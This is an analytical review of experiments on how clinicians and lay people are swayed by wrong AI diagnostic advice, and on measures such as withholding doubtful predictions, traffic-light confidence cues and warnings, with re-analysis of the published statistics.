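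In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists GPT-4's answers exactly as the model had written them, including its mistakes. The 101 American radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience in medicine. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short history and one or two CT or MRI images, typing a diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

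A control group of 24 worked without the LLM. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each format needed its own prompt, and GPT-4's accuracy varied between formats.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
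| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no support | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges run between diagnoses with a sound explanation and diagnoses with a faulty one. For the list, following means giving GPT-4's first choice.

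Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the control group. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points, though the confidence interval for that difference starts at 0.3. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

The results for wrong diagnoses don't support this. Based on the published percentages, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 28 of 92 decisions (30%) with step-by-step reasoning and in 34 of 120 (28%) with a single diagnosis. The difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the reasoning may have helped or hurt somewhat, but there is no sign that the step-by-step group did better because it caught more errors.

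The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also received better advice. GPT-4 was right on one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. Since radiologists followed about nine in ten right diagnoses, that one case could have raised their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point difference. The step-by-step group was still more accurate after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, so the reasoning probably had some effect, perhaps by persuading radiologists to accept right diagnoses they would otherwise have doubted.

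In a stricter check, the team kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists were right in 94% of these cases with it, 96% with the list, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% without support. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and given such high scores, GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight, so the check doesn't show how radiologists dealt with errors.

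Another result gives reason to doubt that the radiologists examined GPT-4's reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty steps, they followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the steps were sound. They may have recognized the right diagnosis and not cared how GPT-4 reached it, which would be sensible but would also mean that they weren't judging the steps.

The list did worst. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, most radiologists still gave it as their diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list and radiologists only had to choose it.

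The seven errors in the list format also occurred in partly different cases from the other formats' errors, and some may have been unusually tempting. The published results don't include how often unaided radiologists made the same mistakes. Still, the gap between 30% and at least 63% is large, and it is evidence against the idea that showing alternatives makes doctors more critical.

### Lay people and a persuasive text

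Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also used natural errors, but chose the images so that the AI was wrong about a roughly fixed share of them. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, but the results below are from the December 2025 preprint.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether marks on the skin were melanomas or harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Some saw only this, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. The table gives the change in accuracy from people's unaided answers, in percentage points.

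| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM's text produced the largest gain and the largest loss. But the loss is between 1.6 and 1.7 times the gain in every row, so the break-even share of wrong predictions only ranges from 37% with the prediction alone to 39% with the LLM's text. The text made people rely on the AI more without making them any better at choosing when to rely on it. The AI was wrong only 17% of the time, so relying on it more helped, and people with the LLM's text improved the most overall (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone).

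GPT-4V's explanations misled people even though they contained little that was made up. A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V had to justify them, whether they were right or wrong. In one example, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. That is a real warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too, which a person with no medical training has no way of knowing. When the AI was right, the LLM's explanations helped people more than the other kinds did, even if dermatologists had rated them as poor.

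### Primary care physicians with little accuracy to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of rashes and other skin conditions, with no patient history, and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. With its help, the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 11.5% to about 33%, and the share of answers with the right diagnosis among the three rose from 16.1% to about 60%.

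In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians were resilient to the AI's errors and performed best with its prediction alone. Both statements match the averages in the preprint, but neither is firmly established.

Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 points when it came with the LLM's explanation. The confidence interval for the effect of adding the explanation runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so the experiment provides no good evidence that the explanation helped physicians and only weak evidence that it hindered them.

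Xu and colleagues measured physicians' resilience to wrong AI advice by whether their accuracy fell when the AI was wrong. Accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation, but it had little room to fall. The physicians named the right condition only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so they could lose at most 11.5 percentage points. If they had abandoned 35% of their right answers after wrong advice, as the physicians in Chanda's study did, their accuracy would have fallen by only 4 points, or by less if the images the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Among the roughly 38 physicians who got the LLM's explanations, that would be about four answers in total.

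Accuracy also stays the same when a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for another. A doctor who first thought a rash was eczema and then accepted the AI's equally wrong suggestion of psoriasis would count as unaffected. A more informative measure would be how often the AI's wrong diagnosis appeared in physicians' final answers but not their first ones.

Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. That may be true of specialists, but these physicians' first diagnosis was wrong nearly nine times out of ten. Being able to list several diagnoses may have protected them more. After seeing the AI's advice, they ranked the right diagnosis second or third in about 27% of cases, up from 5%. So they often added the AI's suggestion to their list while keeping their own first choice, which someone choosing between melanoma and mole cannot do.

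One clear benefit of the LLM's explanations was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with them (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). Xu and colleagues found that, even when the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the LLM's explanations than with the other explanations. A doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis may ask a colleague or order a test. Among lay people, however, confidence matched accuracy less well when the LLM explained a wrong prediction.

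### When the explanation comes first

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, also reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. But it adds that LLM explanations led to "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw them before forming their own judgment. Zewe also mentions that people deferred more when the explanation came first, but doesn't single out physicians.

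The two accounts can both be right because they draw on different measures. The claim of resilience is about accuracy, and the preprint links it to physicians who answered before they saw the AI's output. The claim of deference comes from comparing physicians who answered before seeing the output with those who saw it first. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the participants to answer alone and then again with the AI, and the other half to answer with the AI and then reconsider after its output had disappeared. Among physicians who got LLM explanations, the share of "deferential" participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first.

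Each of the eight conditions had about 19 of the 153 physicians, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. Its margin of error is around 30 points. The groups of lay people were four times as large, and among them putting the AI first raised the share by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant either.

The measure of deference is also flawed. The team called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. This makes sense for lay people, who were usually right unaided. But a physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still have about a three-in-four chance of being wrong in all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential.

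For the same reason, it is no surprise that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, and the beginners in Dratsch's mammography experiment fit it, but the definition of deferential would produce some of this pattern by itself. The definition also weakens the comparison between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students (the confidence interval starts at 0.4), but it would also be higher if the students simply knew less dermatology.

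Xu and colleagues call their result "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but the final answers give little support for this. Physicians who started with the AI ended up 2.0 points less accurate than those who started alone, with a confidence interval from 9.1 points worse to 5.0 points better. Lay people who started with the AI ended up half a point more accurate than those who started alone.

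Some evidence favours giving the advice before doctors answer, at least for overall accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which GPs diagnosed computer-simulated patients. Suggestions improved the GPs' accuracy when given before they had formed a first idea, but had little effect afterwards. This is consistent with doctors holding on to their first diagnosis whether the advice is good or bad. If so, asking for the doctor's own answer first would reduce both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice, and the better order would depend on how often the AI is wrong.

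### Citations that seem to support the answer

The errors in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues were also natural. An open-weight LLM, Llama-4 Scout, answered multiple-choice dermatology questions using passages the system had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook. Most of the physicians were experienced, and 20 of the 46 had practised for at least ten years after their specialist training.

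Each physician first answered alone, then saw the LLM's answer with up to five cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. The team hid the names of the sources so that their reputations would not influence the physicians. Physicians rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the LLM's answer, regardless of what they thought of that answer. They then kept or changed their own answers.

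| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the LLM's right answer after a first mistake | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the LLM was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have support, but in only 2 of 25 when it did not. The difference of 57 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22. Even with so few cases, it is much larger than chance alone would explain.

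However, the physicians rated the support themselves, and it was not randomized. They gave the rating after seeing the LLM's answer and just before deciding whether to accept it. A convincing passage may have changed a physician's mind. But a physician who already doubted their own answer may have found the LLM's answer plausible and then read the passages more generously. Some questions may also have had two nearly equal options, which would make physicians more willing to switch and make a passage about either option look supportive. Perceived support would correlate with switching to the LLM's answer in all three cases, but the citation would cause the switch only in the first.

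Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether citations reduced resistance overall, because no group saw answers without citations. Perhaps physicians would have abandoned about the same 17 right answers if the LLM had cited nothing. They cite some causal evidence from outside medicine, an experiment in which people reported more trust in an LLM's answers when the answers had citations, even randomly selected ones. Those people were not physicians, and the result concerns only stated trust.

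### A useful signal that physicians overrated

The physicians had reason to pay attention to the citations, because the LLM was more often right in disagreements when a citation seemed supportive. In 219 of the 736 decisions, the physician and the LLM at first disagreed and one of them was right. The LLM was right in 121 of the 144 such cases (84%) where a citation seemed supportive and in 50 of the 75 (67%) where none did.

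But apparent support was only a weak sign that an answer was right, because 23 of the 48 wrong answers that a physician should have resisted also seemed to have it. Physicians still relied on it heavily. They gave up their own answer in three-quarters of these disagreements when the LLM's answer seemed to have support, but in only a quarter when it didn't, even though the LLM was still right twice as often as they were in those cases. Physicians also rejected 33 of the 50 right answers that lacked apparent support, so their 92% resistance to wrong answers without it is weak evidence of good judgment.

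As a result, the physicians would have done better to copy the LLM. The published counts imply that it was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians after they had seen its answers. Advising them to distrust citations in general would probably have widened this gap, since they made 93 of their 110 corrections when they thought a citation supported the LLM.

A wrong answer can seem well supported even when the source it cites is real. Suppose a question asks for the best treatment for a pregnant woman with a certain rash. The LLM picks a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy and cites a passage saying that the drug clears the rash. The passage is genuine and covers the right disease and drug, but it doesn't address whether the drug is safe in pregnancy. Chanda and colleagues think that physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that prove an answer from passages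 that are merely on the same subject.

### Reconciling the results

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each team measured. Spitzer's main result averages over right and wrong advice, and the advantage it shows for step-by-step reasoning seems to come mostly from the right advice. Xu's physicians gave few right answers before seeing the advice, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Chanda's physicians started with many right answers, and in the 92 decisions where the LLM was wrong, the share they got right fell from 52% to 34%. These results can be explained without assuming that reasoning protects radiologists from wrong advice, or that primary care physicians are harder to mislead than dermatology specialists.

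Differences between the tasks could still each make Chanda's physicians look easier to mislead than Xu's, even if both groups trusted the AI equally. A radiologist who types a diagnosis has to decide on one, while a physician who lists three can hedge. In a multiple-choice question, the wrong answer is always one that an examiner considered tempting, and switching to it takes a single click.

Greater expertise does not explain who resisted the wrong advice, because Chanda's physicians worked in the specialty that the questions covered and were not the best at resisting it. Expertise may affect whether an explanation is useful. The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* did slightly better on average with explanations than with predictions alone, and they could judge the features that the AI named, which Xu's lay participants could not do.

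Whether clinicians answered before seeing the advice doesn't explain the differences either. Chanda's physicians all answered before they saw the LLM's answer, and many still abandoned their own. Spitzer's radiologists answered only once per case, with the LLM's advice already available, yet they rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. The tasks and measures differed, so the comparison is rough, but if answering first protected strongly against wrong advice, one would expect the opposite result.

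Giving readers something to check seems necessary but is clearly not enough. Chanda's experiment made physicians rate every passage they were given. When the passages failed this check, physicians almost never gave up a right answer, but nearly half of the wrong answers passed. Step-by-step reasoning has a similar weakness, because the steps lead to whatever answer the LLM gives. All four of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in that format came with faulty reasoning, but radiologists rejected them no more often than wrong diagnoses with hardly any reasoning.

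Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the answer and the evidence separately. Right and wrong answers would come with passages that support them, contradict them, or are only on the same subject, or with no passages. The experiment would require planted errors and many more decisions. To detect a fall in resistance to wrong advice from 80% to 60%, each condition would need roughly 80 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the advice was wrong, compared with the 23 and 25 that Chanda's team had.

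## Trials of ways to limit the harm

An explanation leaves the clinician to find the error. A hospital could instead try to detect likely errors and either hide them or label them as doubtful, or it could warn staff that the system makes mistakes. Researchers have tested hiding and labelling with clinicians, and warnings with students and other members of the public.

### Withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong

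In selective prediction, the AI withholds predictions that may be wrong and notifies the user when it does. Researchers have often estimated the benefit by simulation. They collect answers to the same cases from the AI and from unaided clinicians, then calculate their combined performance if clinicians handled only the cases where the AI withheld a prediction. This assumes that clinicians who are told the AI has withheld a prediction will decide exactly as they would without AI.

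In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, about three-quarters of them physicians. As in the team's earlier trial of heatmaps, the clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, judging how likely each of the three diagnoses was and choosing the treatment. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. The team randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to see only the more reliable ones. In place of a withheld score, the second group read "the model defers to you".

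The model made three predictions for each of 45 patients, and 75% of the 135 were right. The wrong ones were the model's own errors. The team used the known answers to choose 28 predictions to withhold, rather than building a filter to find the wrong ones. It included three correct predictions (about 11% of the 28) to imitate a filter that sometimes withholds a good prediction.

A hospital doesn't know the correct answers in advance, so its filter would have to rely on signs such as the model's uncertainty, and would withhold many more correct predictions. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians respond to a nearly ideal filter, though even this one let through roughly a quarter of the model's errors.

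The table covers only decisions about the 28 predictions. It shows unnecessary treatments as a share of cases where the patient did not have the condition, and missed treatments as a share of cases where the patient had it.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

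Withholding the wrong predictions was better than showing them, because it prevented almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments and led to about as many missed ones. But clinicians still missed about a third more treatments than they had without AI, a statistically significant increase.

On these figures, withholding recovered five of the 12 points of accuracy lost to wrong predictions. The true recovery may be larger, because clinicians treated 58% of the present conditions and left 59% of the absent ones untreated, so their overall accuracy should be between 58% and 59%, not 55%. The figures are probably inconsistent because the team estimated each one with a separate statistical model.

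The results for diagnosis were less worrying. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% with the predictions withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with withholding, but chance could explain the increase. Diagnoses of absent conditions fell from 28% to 21%. The team chose the sample size to measure diagnostic accuracy, so although the increase in missed treatments was significant, the study was not mainly designed to measure it.

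### Why a notice of deferral is not neutral

Some clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" as a weak "no", which would explain the pattern in the diagnoses. They would have diagnosed the condition less often whether or not the patient had it, leaving accuracy about the same. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Before seeing any deferrals, participants had to confirm that when the model deferred, it might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. But people can confirm this and still forget it by the fifth patient.

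The predictions that stayed on the screen could also have distracted clinicians from the missing one. Suppose the AI scores pneumonia at 85 and heart failure at 20, and defers on COPD. The clinician now has a cause for the patient's breathlessness and may not look hard for another, even though the patient could have both pneumonia and COPD. Jabbour and colleagues similarly suggest that clinicians give more weight to diagnoses they have just seen because these come to mind more easily.

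If so, the AI might do less harm by withholding all three predictions for a patient whenever one of them is uncertain. But the 28 withheld predictions belonged to 23 patients, so the AI would also have to withhold the other 41 predictions for those patients, most of which were right.

The team's third suggestion is that a deferral makes the case seem harder, so clinicians switch from quick, intuitive judgment to slower analysis, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate the cases as slightly harder, with an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4 when predictions were withheld, compared with 1.17 without AI. That difference seems too small to explain an 11-point rise in missed treatments.

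As in the 2023 trial, everyone first assessed the patients without AI, so tiredness could also have caused some of the missed treatments. A third group working without AI throughout would have shown whether it did.

Clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work seemed to cope better with deferrals. Withholding raised missed treatments from 35% to 37% among them, and from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had not used such tools. Jabbour and colleagues call the two groups AI-experienced and AI-naive, but the survey asked about decision-support tools, not all of which use AI.

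This comparison doesn't establish that experience solves the problem, because it was exploratory and only 78 of the 259 clinicians had any experience. The confidence interval for their missed treatments with withholding runs from 24% to 52%. The experienced clinicians were also older, and more of them were physicians. Their profession probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their age, or whatever led them to use such tools, might still explain it.

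### How good the filter would have to be

Withholding had a modest benefit even with a nearly ideal filter. It raised treatment accuracy by five points on 28 of the 135 predictions, or about one point across all of them.

A real filter would also hide useful predictions. Most of the 107 predictions that everyone in the AI part of the study saw were right. Treatment accuracy on these cases was 76% without AI and 81% or 83% with it, depending on the group. Hiding one of these predictions would therefore lower accuracy by about six points, while hiding a wrong one would raise it by five. On these rough figures, withholding improves accuracy only if more than 6 / (6 + 5), or 55%, of the withheld predictions are wrong.

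A larger share of the hidden predictions must be wrong if the notice itself does harm. With the predictions withheld, clinicians were seven points less accurate than without AI. If the notice did the same harm when the hidden prediction was right, hiding it would lower accuracy by 13 points instead of six, and the threshold would rise to 13 / (13 + 5), or 72%. Only a quarter of this model's predictions were wrong, so a filter would have to be much better than chance at finding them.

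### A traffic light next to the chatbot's advice

Labelling doubtful advice avoids the problem of the missing prediction, because clinicians can still read everything. Qazi's group tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. As in the group's earlier trial, physicians diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. All 72 participants had trained in using LLMs, this time for at least ten hours, and the advice came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1.

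One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues whenever they opened the panel containing the advice. The first cue, at the top, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second, below it, was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to very large. Syfrah (2026), a website that copies trial registrations, still listed a target of 50 participants in March 2026, two months after recruitment began. If the team decided to recruit 22 more after looking at early results, the evidence would be weaker than the interval indicates. Otherwise, the larger sample is an advantage.

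The paper calls the cues a behavioural nudge, a term usually applied to changes in how a choice is presented. But the light also gave physicians a second opinion. It displayed the average confidence of three LLMs that rated each recommendation, so a red light signalled that the advice was suspect. This is useful if the raters are good. The trial's registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which also gave the advice.

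The 7.6 points could therefore come from the second opinion, from the reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, or from physicians reading more carefully simply because they saw a light. To separate these effects, researchers could show some physicians only the accuracy figure, and others a light whose colour was unrelated to the quality of the advice. This matters to hospitals because displaying an accuracy figure costs almost nothing, while the raters would have to be run on every case.

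Planted errors may also make the raters seem more accurate than they are. GPT-5.1 rated text containing a deliberately inserted mistake, which it might well detect. When GPT-5.1 makes an error itself, it may rate its own wrong answer highly. The other two models could make the same mistake if they were trained on similar texts or if the case is confusing. The light could then be orange or even green for a wrong diagnosis, and physicians who had learned to trust it might check less than they would without a light.

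### What the average leaves open

The trial's abstract reports one average for all six vignettes, without separate results for flawed and sound advice. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they must have raised scores on the three vignettes with flawed advice by about 15 points. That is roughly half of the estimated 28-point loss from flawed advice in the group's earlier trial.

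But the cues may also have discouraged physicians from following good advice. According to the registration, the light was red if the three LLM raters' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. The average will not often reach 100%, so much of the good advice may have carried an orange light, which was meant to keep physicians cautious.

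Even a small cost of this kind would matter outside the experiment, where far less than half of the advice should be wrong. Suppose that the cues lowered scores by 1.9 points on vignettes with sound advice. To produce an average gain of 7.6, they must have raised scores by 17.1 points on the others. With a chatbot that is wrong in 10% of cases, the average effect would be

0.1 × 17.1 − 0.9 × 1.9 = 0.

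A loss of about two points on sound advice would cancel the benefit, and a trial of this size could easily miss a loss that small. If the light encouraged physicians to accept sound advice they would otherwise have doubted, the cues would be worth having at any error rate. The registration lists the effect under each colour of light as a secondary question, and those results would be more useful to a hospital than the overall average.

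### Warning people in advance

A general warning is much simpler than a filter or a set of raters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments. They also asked whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it.

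None of the participants were clinicians. The first experiment used 175 university students with an average age of 18.5, and the other two used 198 and 243 people from a paid online panel. All of them looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. The rule was easy. In one version, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and in the other it was negative.

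Participants classified 60 samples while seeing a simulated AI's label for each, then 25 more without the AI. The AI mislabelled all ten samples in which the colours were split 60 to 40 in favour of one particular colour, and labelled the rest correctly.

Some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. In the later experiments, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but never had AI help. The table shows participants' error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

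| Experiment and group | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In the third experiment, the warning hardly helped while the AI was on. Warned participants made eight times as many errors as those without AI, on samples that anyone could classify by eye. In the second experiment, which used the same warning and a similar panel, the warning clearly helped, so the effect of a warning on people's immediate decisions seems unreliable.

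There is better evidence that warnings reduced the bias people took over from the AI. In all three experiments, people who had read about the AI's errors made fewer mistakes after it was switched off than people who had not, by 9 to 14 points, and chance is unlikely to have produced the same pattern three times. In the third experiment, warned participants did not differ significantly from those who had never used the AI after it was switched off, while unwarned participants still did worse. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

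Vicente and Matute also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. The students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. The wording is easy to change, so a developer might as well follow the advice, though it may achieve little.

People can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its answers are wrong. The students who received no information about accuracy made the most errors, even though their later estimate of how often the AI had been wrong, 22%, was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17%. A warning can only prompt people to check, and these students could check by glancing at the colours. A physician who reads that a chatbot is wrong in 20% of cases may have no comparable way to test its diagnosis, and if the physician alone would be wrong in 30%, following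 the chatbot would still lead to fewer errors.

Experiments with medical participants give little reason to expect much benefit from warning users that the advice may be wrong. Incorrect alerts misled students in Lyell's experiment despite a warning, and a video about AI's weaknesses did not clearly help radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's.

Warnings can also make people distrust a good system. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias. In their own experiment, participants did about equally well with and without a warning when the AI was right. But they would have classified nearly all of those samples correctly without the AI, so ignoring its advice would have barely reduced their accuracy.

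### What each measure needs, and the errors it leaves

| Measure | What a hospital needs | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding doubtful predictions | A filter that finds wrong predictions without hiding many right ones | Treatments missed after a deferral, and wrong predictions the filter lets through |
| A traffic light | Several models to rate each recommendation, and clinicians who take notice of the light | Wrong advice that the raters also believe, and good advice that clinicians reject because of the light |
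| A general warning | A sentence on the screen | Many of the errors clinicians would have accepted anyway |

Withholding and labelling AI advice both depend on detecting errors before the clinician decides, so they are weakest when the AI is confidently wrong. For example, a filter that flagged only uncertain scores would have let through most of the high pneumonia scores from the age-biased model in Jabbour's 2023 trial.

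If a hospital has a good detector, the choice between withholding and labelling depends partly on which mistake is worse. Withholding suits an AI whose errors mostly lead to unnecessary treatment, since it prevented almost all of that harm. It is riskier where a missed treatment could be fatal. Labelling keeps the possible diagnosis in view, but physicians may still follow the wrong advice. The two trials can't show which is better, because they used different tasks, kinds of error and scores.

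Other measures need no detector. Asking clinicians for their own answer before they see the AI's takes extra time and makes them more attached to their answer, whether or not it is right. In the hotline experiment, flagging a risk instead of recommending an action reduced the influence of both good and bad advice. Training takes hours of staff time, and no trial has yet isolated its benefit. A hospital could combine any of these measures with a filter or a light, but it would have to measure missed and unnecessary treatments separately, because average accuracy can recover while patients go without drugs they need.

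## How far the results carry over to practice

A hospital deciding whether a filter or a warning light is worth its cost needs to know how much harm wrong AI advice does on its own wards. Most estimates come from experiments in which the AI was wrong unusually often and no patient's care depended on the answer. In many of them, the experimenters also invented the AI's mistakes.

### How often the AI was wrong

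The advice was wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and for half the cases in several vignette studies. Sánchez objects that 12 in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. He thinks the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

He is right about the total harm. Even Dratsch's very experienced readers gave the wrong grade to 54.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, or about 16% of all test mammograms. If only 3% of the suggestions had been wrong, they could have misled readers on at most 3% of the mammograms.

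The harm done by each error, *h*, could rise as errors become rarer, because clinicians may stop checking the AI's advice. But they would also have better reason to trust it, and accepting more of its good advice would raise *g*. After months with one tool, they might also learn which cases it gets wrong.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, varied the AI's error rate. They had 20 chest radiologists and ten residents read 120 chest X-rays without AI, then divided them into two groups of equal ability. Both groups read the X-rays again, one with an accurate AI and the other with a weaker version trained on a tenth of the data. The readers did not know there were two versions. According to RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), the accurate version raised the share of cancers that readers found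 from 53% to 63%, while the weaker one brought no improvement.

Readers changed their original reading to follow the accurate AI in 67% of cases (224 of 334) and the weaker one in 59% (229 of 386). This difference could reflect greater trust in the accurate AI, but it could also arise because more of that AI's suggestions were correct. If readers accepted 75% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones from either AI, the totals would still be 67% and 59% if 77% of the accurate AI's suggestions and 54% of the weaker one's were correct. The comparison therefore doesn't show that readers accepted a larger share of the accurate AI's errors.

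Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, used a design better suited to this question. They randomly assigned physicians to receive advice from either a classifier that was right 47% of the time or an improved version that was right 84% of the time. They made the improved version by replacing 65% of the classifier's wrong answers with correct ones, so its remaining mistakes were all in the original too. Comparing how often physicians accepted those shared mistakes would isolate the effect of the AI's reliability.

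Some evidence suggests that clinicians don't become more cautious after encountering errors within a single session. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* reports that varying the order in which physicians saw right and wrong suggestions didn't affect how readily they accepted later ones. Choudhury's participants also kept accepting about half of the errors after the AI's first mistake. But a single session can't show how months of nearly faultless advice would affect clinicians.

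Some tools in clinical use are also often wrong. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. An experiment in which a third of the advice is wrong does not exaggerate how often a tool like that errs.

### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors can be unrealistic. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the researchers placed false boxes on chest X-rays by hand, and they acknowledge that a real product's errors might be distributed differently and have different confidence levels.

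In Lee's experiment, the weaker AI made its natural errors mostly on the harder cases. It was wrong on 5% of the easy X-rays, 55% of the moderately difficult ones and 72% of the hard ones. Clinicians get fewer hard cases right on their own, so wrong advice can change fewer right answers, but they may also be less sure of those answers and give them up more easily.

Planted errors aren't consistently easier or harder to spot than errors an AI makes on its own. Tschandl's random diagnoses were sometimes obviously wrong, while Gaube's and Qazi's teams took care to make the planted errors believable.

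Small studies of how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice have had conflicting results. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians reading chest X-rays were right 25% of the time when the AI was wrong, the same as clinicians without AI. The paper takes this as a sign that they did not rely heavily on wrong predictions. But like Xu's primary care physicians, they had low accuracy to begin with, so wrong advice could not lower it much.

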